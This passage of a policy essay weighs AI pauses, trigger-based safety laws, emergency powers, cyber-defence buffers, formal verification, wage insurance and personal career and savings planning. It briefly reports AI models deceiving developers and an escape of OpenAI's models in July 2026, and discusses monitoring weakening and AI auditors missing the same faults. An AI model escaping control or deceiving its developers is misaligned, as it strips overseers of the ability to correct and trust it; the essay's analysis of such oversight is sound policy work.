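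Progress may also catch up suddenly after a pause. While large training runs stop, companies can still buy chips and test ideas on small models. If this work produced half of a usual year's progress, the first large model after a one-year pause could, at the latest pace, do tasks about three times as long as its predecessor could. The pause would have delayed progress by six months instead of twelve, and institutions would face the whole increase at once. A speed limit that continued after the pause would spread out the increase.

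### Using the time

Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models do misbehave in ways that shed light on those dangers, and he thinks another year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a reason not to wait too long: monitoring becomes less reliable as AI research becomes more automated (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

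Amodei is right about research that needs capable models to study, but much other preparation does not need them. Legislators could have drafted rules in 2023, and regulators could have trained inspectors and begun work on the missing metrics. A delay is most useful for work like this, which takes a long time and would not go much faster with better AI. Whoever orders a pause needs to say in advance what must be finished before it ends and who will check. Otherwise, developers may restart when they lose patience, or keep waiting after the useful work is done.

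Organisations may not use extra time to prepare. The US government published its first post-quantum encryption standards in August 2024, which gave organisations more than two years to start replacing vulnerable systems before the announcements of December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their own several years from now, but moved the date to the first half of 2027 after their models found the weaknesses.

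## Helping institutions adapt faster

The alternative to slowing AI down is to respond to it faster. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which abilities developers create and how widely those abilities spread. They compare it to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

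Institutions can interrupt harm from AI at different points, by avoiding it, defending against it, or remedying it. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company can avoid many of the emails by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself against the rest by letting very few people open sensitive files, so that most employees have no secrets to reveal. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents among the real ones can remedy some of the harm by making the theft less valuable.

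Someone has to identify each such risk, choose a response, and carry it out. AI can speed up the first two steps, but the last is often a bottleneck. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers had become common knowledge.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can save time by writing a rule now that takes effect when a specified event happens, so that an official only has to confirm the event. The hypothetical legislature with the backlog takes 18 months to decide a matter, and a rule already in place would remove that wait.

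California and New York have passed laws of this type for AI. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, as Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* explains. These larger companies must publish the levels of ability at which they would consider a model potentially catastrophic, and how they would respond. New York's RAISE Act first defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment changed the criterion to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

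| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, with an amendment on 27 March 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time allowed for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

Both laws require companies to report a "critical safety incident". Pozza, Scott and White describe the shorter deadline as one of New York's marked departures from California's law. The shorter deadline would matter most in a hard takeoff. If Vinge's 100-hour takeoff began with an incident that the company noticed at once, New York would receive the report at least 28 hours before the takeoff ended. California might not receive it until almost eleven days after the takeoff ended, unless the company saw an imminent risk of death or serious injury and therefore had to report within 24 hours.

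Both laws mainly require a report, and officials then have to decide how to respond, with the usual delays. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out several requirements of an earlier bill, SB 1047, including annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

The trigger is also narrow. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if someone dies or is injured. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so it would not have met that test, though it might have counted under the category for models that deceive their developers.

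A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, then after two years a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 calculations by using about 10^25, and the law won't cover the new model.

Broader triggers would catch more dangers but raise more false alarms. A trigger might detect 90% of real emergencies but also go off in 5% of quiet months. If a real emergency occurs in one month out of a hundred, about 85% of the alarms will be false. An automatic response should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse, such as sending inspectors into a company rather than closing it.

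Stronger responses need emergency powers, and an expiry date limits the damage if a government misuses them. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations immediately, but these lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can then make new regulations, which need Parliament's approval in the same way. A similar law for AI could let a minister suspend a model for 30 days.

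An expiry date limits a power much less if the person who holds the power can also renew it. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force in 2025.

### Earlier warning

Governments can learn what an AI model can do before its release if the developer lets them test it. In May 2024, this early access was still unreliable. Bernardi and colleagues cite reports that Britain's AI Safety Institute had not received it for leading models, partly because companies found it hard to coordinate with institutes in several countries. By the end of that year, the British institute and its American counterpart had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

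These tests come too late if the danger begins while only the developer's staff are using the model. SB 53 covers part of this gap. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the results to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. At the latest pace, the length of tasks AI can do grows by almost 80% in three months, so an assessment may be badly out of date before the next one arrives.

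Forecasts of specific AI abilities are more useful than predicted dates for superintelligence because people can see from them what to prepare for. AI companies run trials to measure how much their models help novices with the steps of making a biological weapon. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, treats this as a clear enough forecast to justify starting work on defences, such as stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

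### AI tools for reasoning and negotiation

AI could also help people decide faster. In his 1993 paper, Vinge called this kind of help intelligence amplification and thought it might be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building a mind from scratch. He wanted software that made a team more effective than its members working alone, and decision aids that both informed their users and took guidance from them.

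In 1998, the chess players Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament that included grandmasters who also had computers, largely because the amateurs were better at directing their programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves.

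Amplification worked in chess, but only for a limited time. Everyone agrees on the aim of chess, so a better player can take over completely. A government also has to decide what it wants, and people have a reason to keep making that decision even when a machine is better at the analysis.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build and test tools for reasoning, advice and deal-making early enough for them to be in wide use when an intelligence explosion begins. For example, two governments might each privately tell a negotiating tool the worst terms they would accept. If those terms overlapped, the tool would propose a deal in between, and neither government would have to reveal its limit to the other. Either government could still lie about its limit to get better terms.

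Some experimental evidence supports such tools. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), small groups of British participants gave their opinions on political questions, and an AI system wrote a statement for each group to endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. That advantage is modest, and it may not carry over to governments negotiating over weapons, which have much more to lose than strangers in an experiment.

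The main danger of these tools is that people come to depend on the systems they are trying to judge. Bernardi and colleagues describe how this could happen unintentionally. AI produces work and records too complicated for people to check, so people use AI auditors, and eventually nobody can tell whether the auditors are right. A regulator might also take advice about an AI company from that company's own model.

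Adding more AI auditors may not help. Two auditors that each miss 10% of faults together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but copies of the same model will probably miss the same faults, so the figure stays close to 10%. Using models from different developers should reduce the overlap, though models trained on similar data may still have some of the same weaknesses. An agency can test an auditor by planting known faults in the material and counting how many it finds. It can also have staff decide a sample of cases without AI, which is slower but keeps them able to notice when the AI's advice is wrong.

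### How long defenders have

Some defences need to be ready before attackers can use the same AI. Keeping dangerous abilities from spreading gets harder as they become cheaper to develop. Bernardi and colleagues report that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at this rate, an ability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost $10 million after four years and $100,000 after eight. A permanent ban would have to cover smaller and smaller organisations, and eventually individuals.

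Toner therefore proposes using the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when people can see what attackers will soon be able to do and ends when attackers can do it. Governments can lengthen it by slightly delaying the spread or by spotting the ability sooner.

One way to estimate the buffer is to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long these models took to match scores closed models had already reached. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry estimated the gap for cybersecurity alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, as did Britain's AI Security Institute in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

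| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Amazon's Ergo, from the United States | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity ability of GLM-5.3, from China | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity ability of the best open-weight models | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |

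AISI found that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well in simulated attacks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

All these estimates put the buffer at months. Toner conceded that buffers might be too short if AI advanced very fast. They are already too short for anything that involves replacing equipment. Defenders get more time if a developer lets them use a model before releasing it, because the lags in the table are measured from release.

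### Why fixes take so long

Anthropic tried to give defenders this kind of head start through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's update on the programme, the company let selected organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model for defence, and also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic planned to bring in more partners, including governments, before any wider release.

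The model found flaws much faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software since November 2025.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
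| Known to have a fix | 629 |

Only about 12% of the reported flaws had a fix, although some of the reports were recent. Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step in reporting flaws, but the maintainers, many of them volunteers, are also a bottleneck. Companies can fix their own code much faster. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's business customers used a less capable model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

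A security fix doesn't protect users until they install it. On 30 November, Anthropic described an 18-year-old flaw in the code that starts up most servers and said the fix could take months to reach the machines (*Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware*, 2026). Publishing a fix can even help attackers by showing them what was wrong. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which an open-weight model worked out attacks on a popular browser from fixes that had not yet reached its users.

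In October 2026, a wave of serious security flaws became public and strained the specialists who respond to them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought the strain looked like a sign that the system was working, since more people were fixing flaws. This is reasonable if the wave passes, but if new flaws keep arriving faster than people can install fixes, the specialists are in the same position as the legislature with the backlog.

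### Proofs that software cannot crash

Software that provably lacks certain flaws is a more lasting defence. Better AI can't help an attacker find a flaw that isn't there, so this protection continues after the buffer ends.

Programmers usually look for crashes by feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs, a method called fuzzing. Fuzzing can't cover every input, since there are about 10^241 possible inputs of just 100 bytes. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned 239 existing fuzz tests from 123 open-source libraries into mathematical statements about every possible input below 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote proofs that the programs would not crash or misuse memory, and fixed some bugs that blocked the proofs. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed the proofs.

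EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs took a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that this method, called formal verification, used to take years of expert effort. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 9,000 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years.

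The guarantees cover only the parts of each library that the tests use, and only on a simplified model of a computer with a RISC-V chip, whereas most desktop computers and servers use other chips. A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, such as sending a password to the wrong person. The software that runs a verified program may also be faulty. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes tested a verified program for compressing files and found a memory error in the Lean software that ran it.

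Large programs remain difficult to verify. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes verifying widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines as a lower-risk bet, as long as there are concrete plans to get the verified versions adopted. It also recommends other measures that work sooner and on larger programs. Proofs are therefore worthwhile for the small libraries that thousands of other programs depend on, but most other software will still have to rely on fixes.

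### Insurance for lost income

Some people will lose their livelihoods even if institutions respond quickly, and the losses can last. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. More than five years later, these workers still earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job, whereas ordinary unemployment benefit stops when a person finds work. The United States offered wage insurance to workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid half the difference for two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who went from $46,000 a year to $38,000 would have received $4,000 a year.

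Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the scheme paid for itself through higher taxes and lower spending on benefits. This is good evidence that wage insurance helps when a shock hits some industries while others are hiring. It is little evidence for how well it would work if a shock left few jobs, because wage insurance pays only people who find one.

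The American scheme also required evidence that trade had caused the layoff. AI's role would be harder to prove because, as Bernardi and colleagues note, its effects are often indirect and diffuse. For example, a firm might close after losing customers to a rival that uses AI. Insurance that pays regardless of the cause avoids this problem, but it covers more people and costs more.

A widespread shock also strains the insurer. If 2% of workers claim $5,000 each in a year, the cost is $100 per worker, but if 20% claim, it rises to $1,000, and the people paying it are losing income too. Private insurers would struggle to cover this, so a scheme for a large shock needs backing from a government that can borrow or a fund that already has money.

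### What retraining achieves

Retraining has a mixed record, and its benefits arrive slowly. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people. The average effect was close to zero in the short run but became more positive after two or three years.

Studies of the American programme for workers displaced by trade disagree. A 2012 evaluation for the US government found that participants were earning less four years later than similar workers who did not take part. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, relied on the fact that approval depended partly on luck, because some government investigators approved more applications than others. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years. Hyman's method is more convincing because workers who seek help may differ from those who don't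 in ways the records don't show. But even he found that the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the ten years.

Job training works best when it prepares people for occupations where local employers are already hiring. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised earnings by roughly 10–40%. The programmes screen their applicants, so they might do less for people who would not pass the screening. Several trained people for jobs in information technology, which AI has since changed a great deal.

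A training course that doesn't recover its cost until the third year is a poor investment if the occupation changes within two years. Governments that expect rapid change should therefore prefer short courses linked to actual vacancies, and rely on income support for people whose next occupation nobody can predict.

### Sharing the gains

If AI moves income from workers to owners, governments could make everyone an owner. Alaska has done this with oil. Since 1982, a state fund that invests oil revenue has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found no effect of the dividend on total employment, though more people worked part-time.

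But the payments are small. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, or 2% of a $50,000 salary. Paying $10,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost $2.7 trillion. To cover that, a fund that paid out 4% of its value annually would need about $67 trillion, roughly twice the country's yearly output. No government could save that much after a shock had begun, although a fund that owned shares in AI companies would grow faster if those companies did very well.

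*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1% of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. Such a promise can work without any savings. It is another trigger rule and, like a promise between countries to share power, it is easiest to agree on early and hard to enforce later.

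### If change turns out slow

Several of these measures would be worth having even if AI progress stalled. Criminals already exploit software flaws, so fixes and proofs are useful now. Wage insurance paid for itself during ordinary changes in trade. Backup power keeps a hospital open after a storm as well as after a cyberattack, and masks are useful in natural epidemics, though stocks eventually expire. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow change, favour this kind of resilience. Incident reporting costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue.

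If enormous profits never come, a windfall clause costs nothing, and a national fund still owns its investments, though the government will have had less to spend in the meantime.

The case for emergency powers and AI advisers depends much more on change being rapid. A government can abuse an emergency power whether or not AI ever creates an emergency, and officials who adopt AI advice in a hurry risk becoming dependent on it to gain speed they may not need. A legislature that is unsure can draft the emergency law now without passing it. It would still have to debate the law later, but it would save weeks of drafting.

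## What individuals can do

Individuals face the same uncertainty about the speed of change as legislatures, but usually have only one career and limited savings to plan with. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, described three scenarios in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. In the fastest, AI takes over AI research within a couple of years and can do most kinds of work by about 2030. In the middle scenario, bottlenecks such as a shortage of computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

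The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the range should be even wider. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives an 80% chance that AI will transform the world between three and a hundred years from now. He argues that this uncertainty doesn't entitle people to plan for whichever date suits them. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot ignore the risk just because an eruption is unlikely.

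### Robust and reversible choices

A choice is robust if it turns out reasonably well in most scenarios, and reversible if a person can easily undo it. For example, someone who earns $40,000 a year might consider three ways to learn a new skill. With a six-year degree, she would go six years without pay, then earn $40,000 a year more than she does now. With a one-year course, she would go one year without pay, then earn $15,000 a year more. If she studied in the evenings, she would keep her current pay and earn $5,000 a year more from the start. In each case, the extra pay stops once AI can do the new work, and if that happens during the degree, she drops out. The table shows her total gain or loss compared with learning nothing, ignoring fees and taxes.

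| Choice | Slow change: AI does the work after 30 years | Fast change: after 10 years | Very fast change: after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year degree | +$720,000 | −$80,000 | −$160,000 |
| One-year course | +$395,000 | +$95,000 | +$5,000 |
| Evening study | +$150,000 | +$50,000 | +$20,000 |

Each choice is best in one scenario. The one-year course is the most robust, because it comes first or second in all three and never loses money. If she thinks the scenarios are equally likely, the average gain is $165,000 for the course and $160,000 for the degree, but only the degree can leave her worse off. If she is fairly confident that change will be slow, the degree is the better choice.

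She can also make it easier to back out of the degree by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as employers no longer hiring new graduates. Leaving after one year would cost her $40,000 instead of $160,000. Leaving can be hard to reverse too, though she may be able to keep her place by taking a year's leave.

### Skills that gain value as AI improves

In *How not to lose your job to AI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), the best-known careers advice of this kind, Todd argues that when AI takes over part of a job, the remaining parts become bottlenecks and gain value. He looks for skills that are hard for AI, help put AI to work, take other people a long time to learn, or produce things people would buy much more of if they were cheaper. His examples include managing projects, directing AI systems, getting policies through government, and skilled physical work such as wiring data centres.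 He is wary of routine office work and long training, including PhDs and medicine.

History gives this argument some support. After cash machines arrived, the number of tellers in an average American bank branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers grew for two decades. A more recent example is radiologists, who Todd says spend only about a third of their time analysing images. If AI halved that time, each could handle 20% more patients, and a hospital might well hire more of them.

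How AI affects the number of jobs depends on how much more customers want when a service gets cheaper. Most people file one tax return a year, however cheap filing becomes. If AI lets each accountant prepare 50% more returns and demand stays the same, firms need a third fewer accountants.

The main counter-argument is that the valuable skills may not stay valuable. Bank teller numbers began to fall after 2008 as customers moved online. In an Epoch AI model that Todd cites, the same thing happens to human work as a whole. Wages rise about tenfold, then collapse in the late 2030s when AI can do every task. But if people are still needed for even 1% of tasks, wages in the model keep rising. Todd's answer is to "ride the wave" by moving from one bottleneck to the next, but this is hard for anyone who needs years to retrain.

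Some of Todd's advice is already dated. In 2025 he considered long, messy projects relatively safe, partly because AI could then do only about an hour's worth of programming work. By late 2026 it could do about a week's worth. He also expected research taste to be among the last things AI would learn, but in one of the two comparisons described earlier, a model already chose next steps better than human researchers did. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) says that practical advice about AI is often shallow, "perishable" or aimed at a tiny elite. Todd's list is better than that, but it is informed judgement, and nobody has followed people who took the advice and compared them with similar people who didn't.

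Current pay matters as well as future trends. Todd told 80,000 Hours that a student who could become a consultant should not normally train as a plumber, because consultants still earn much more. For example, if one job pays $100,000 and loses 5% a year, and another starts at $60,000 and gains 3% a year, the first pays more for about six years.

### The fall in computer science enrolment

Many American students have already changed their plans. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) found that enrolment in computer and information science fell sharply in autumn 2026, while total enrolment hardly changed.

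| Programme | Computer and information science | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Undergraduate, two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Undergraduate enrolment in computer science at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell by 17% in a year, according to MarketWatch (2026).

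ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reported in August that companies were hiring fewer entry-level developers, so students had some reason to react. AI is probably not the only cause. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions costs and new limits on federal loans for graduate students.

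Someone who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030, and nobody knows what employers will want by then. The outcome also depends on what other students do. Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) found that high salaries drew students into engineering, and that the resulting surplus of graduates a few years later lowered salaries and discouraged new students. If demand for programmers recovers after many students have left the field, those who stayed will face less competition. Leaving will have been the better choice if AI does most of the programming by 2030, unless AI is also doing much of the work in the fields those students chose instead.

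### Labour's share of income

In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) recommends building up savings in case wages collapse. If machines can do a job, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more than the machines cost, and the income goes to whoever owns the machines. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that society would also have less incentive to care about people, because it would need their work less.

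Labour's share of US income, which includes pay and benefits, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That year was on track to be the first below 50% since records began in 1929. Pay can still rise when labour's share falls. If total income grows by 4% while labour's share slips from 50% to 49.6%, total pay rises by about 3.2%.

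AI cannot explain most of the decline. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, uses a different measure, which covers non-farm businesses. Labour's share on that measure had already fallen from 66.2% in late 1960 to between 54% and 57% for most of the period since 2010, before reaching a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, but that workers would struggle to adjust to rapid changes (Reuters' *Fed's Barr*, 2026). The figures are consistent with the argument for saving but do not show that AI will push wages down.

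### Why expected growth pulls against saving

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to connect AI forecasts with interest rates. A simplified version of the standard equation is

r = p + m + c · g

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, p is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance that everyone dies, and g is the expected growth in consumption. The constant c measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If p is 1%, m is zero, c is 1 and g is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If people expect 30% growth instead, they want to borrow against their future wealth, and the rate has to rise to 31% before enough of them will lend. Fear of extinction also raises the rate, because people save less when they think they may not live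 to spend the money.

In their original January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong. The second possibility has looked more plausible since 2026, when AI progress exceeded most people's forecasts.

The same reasoning applies to one person's savings. Suppose she expects her income to grow tenfold in ten years, and an extra dollar will then be worth a tenth as much to her. Saving a dollar makes sense only if it grows more than tenfold in that time, which takes a return of about 26% a year. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* reaches a similar conclusion and tells readers to "take the Italy trip" now. A commenter on the post replied that investments might grow a thousandfold and there might be much better things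 to buy by then, but that capital might also become worthless.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable to a person, but a new cure for an illness they have could make it more valuable.

The interest-rate argument also concerns average income. Someone who expects to lose her job and become poorer while the economy booms may value a dollar more later than she does now. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that save because their wealth may determine their share of the gains from AI. However, if every household doubles its wealth, their shares stay the same.

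The dispute therefore depends on who will receive the gains, whether property rights will survive and what money will buy, and nobody has good evidence on any of these. It mainly concerns large, long-term savings. A reserve of a few months' expenses would also help in an ordinary recession, so the case for having one does not depend on a forecast about AI.

### Following the news without following everything

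People can keep up with AI more easily if they start from the decisions they have to make, since most of what is written about it would not change what they do. A translator might decide to retrain if her rates fall by 20% or her main client switches to AI, and check for both every three months. She would learn of a change six weeks late on average, which hardly matters when she is choosing a one-year course. The same delay in fixing a security flaw in her phone would matter a great deal, so it makes sense to have updates install automatically.

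Ord recommends spending less time on daily AI news, because much of it will be irrelevant if transformative AI takes a decade or more. Todd suggests getting to know well-informed people, and he also discussed "information hygiene" on the Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*. These suggestions are sensible, but they are based on judgement rather than research findings.

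Research on other kinds of news gives some indirect evidence that cutting back helps. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. These users felt slightly better but knew less about the news. *Media's Role in Broadcasting Acute Stress Following the Boston Marathon Bombings* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2014) found that people who followed news of the 2013 attack for six or more hours a day reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the scene. The experiment is stronger evidence because, in the Boston study, anxious people may have watched more news to begin with.

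Coping with uncertainty is harder. For *Two Definitions of Waiting Well* (2016), Kate Sweeny and colleagues followed 230 law graduates through a four-month wait for exam results. Their coping strategies did little to reduce their distress. But those who had worried most responded more productively if they failed, so some worry may be useful preparation. These studies cannot show how people would cope with Toffler's future shock or with uncertainty about AI, which may last for decades instead of ending on a known date. Todd says he feels less stressed when he is doing his part, which may be true of other people too.

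### What one person cannot do

Personal preparation does little against a large shock. Someone who saves 10% of a $50,000 salary for two years has $10,000. A lasting 25% loss of earnings, like that of the Pennsylvania workers, would cost her $12,500 a year, so her savings would not cover the first year's loss. Only public insurance or a similar scheme can spread such losses widely. An individual also cannot secure the hospital that holds her medical records, or make rival AI companies slow down together.

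Todd thinks companies are unlikely to pause AI development voluntarily, so he wants people to build political support for a pause. He also says that organisations working on AI risks need managers, accountants and writers as well as researchers, and that some people could move into these jobs within months. Donations could help too. According to Todd, METR had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two each quarter, so finishing them all would take roughly four to eight years.

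The best time to contribute depends partly on a person's career stage. Todd points out that a senior official can act now, whereas a student may have far more influence after ten years in government, if there is still time to use it. Ord faced a similar choice over whether to write another book, which he thought would take about five years to have much effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book would probably not be too late. Someone who expects transformative AI within two or three years would do better to write something shorter.
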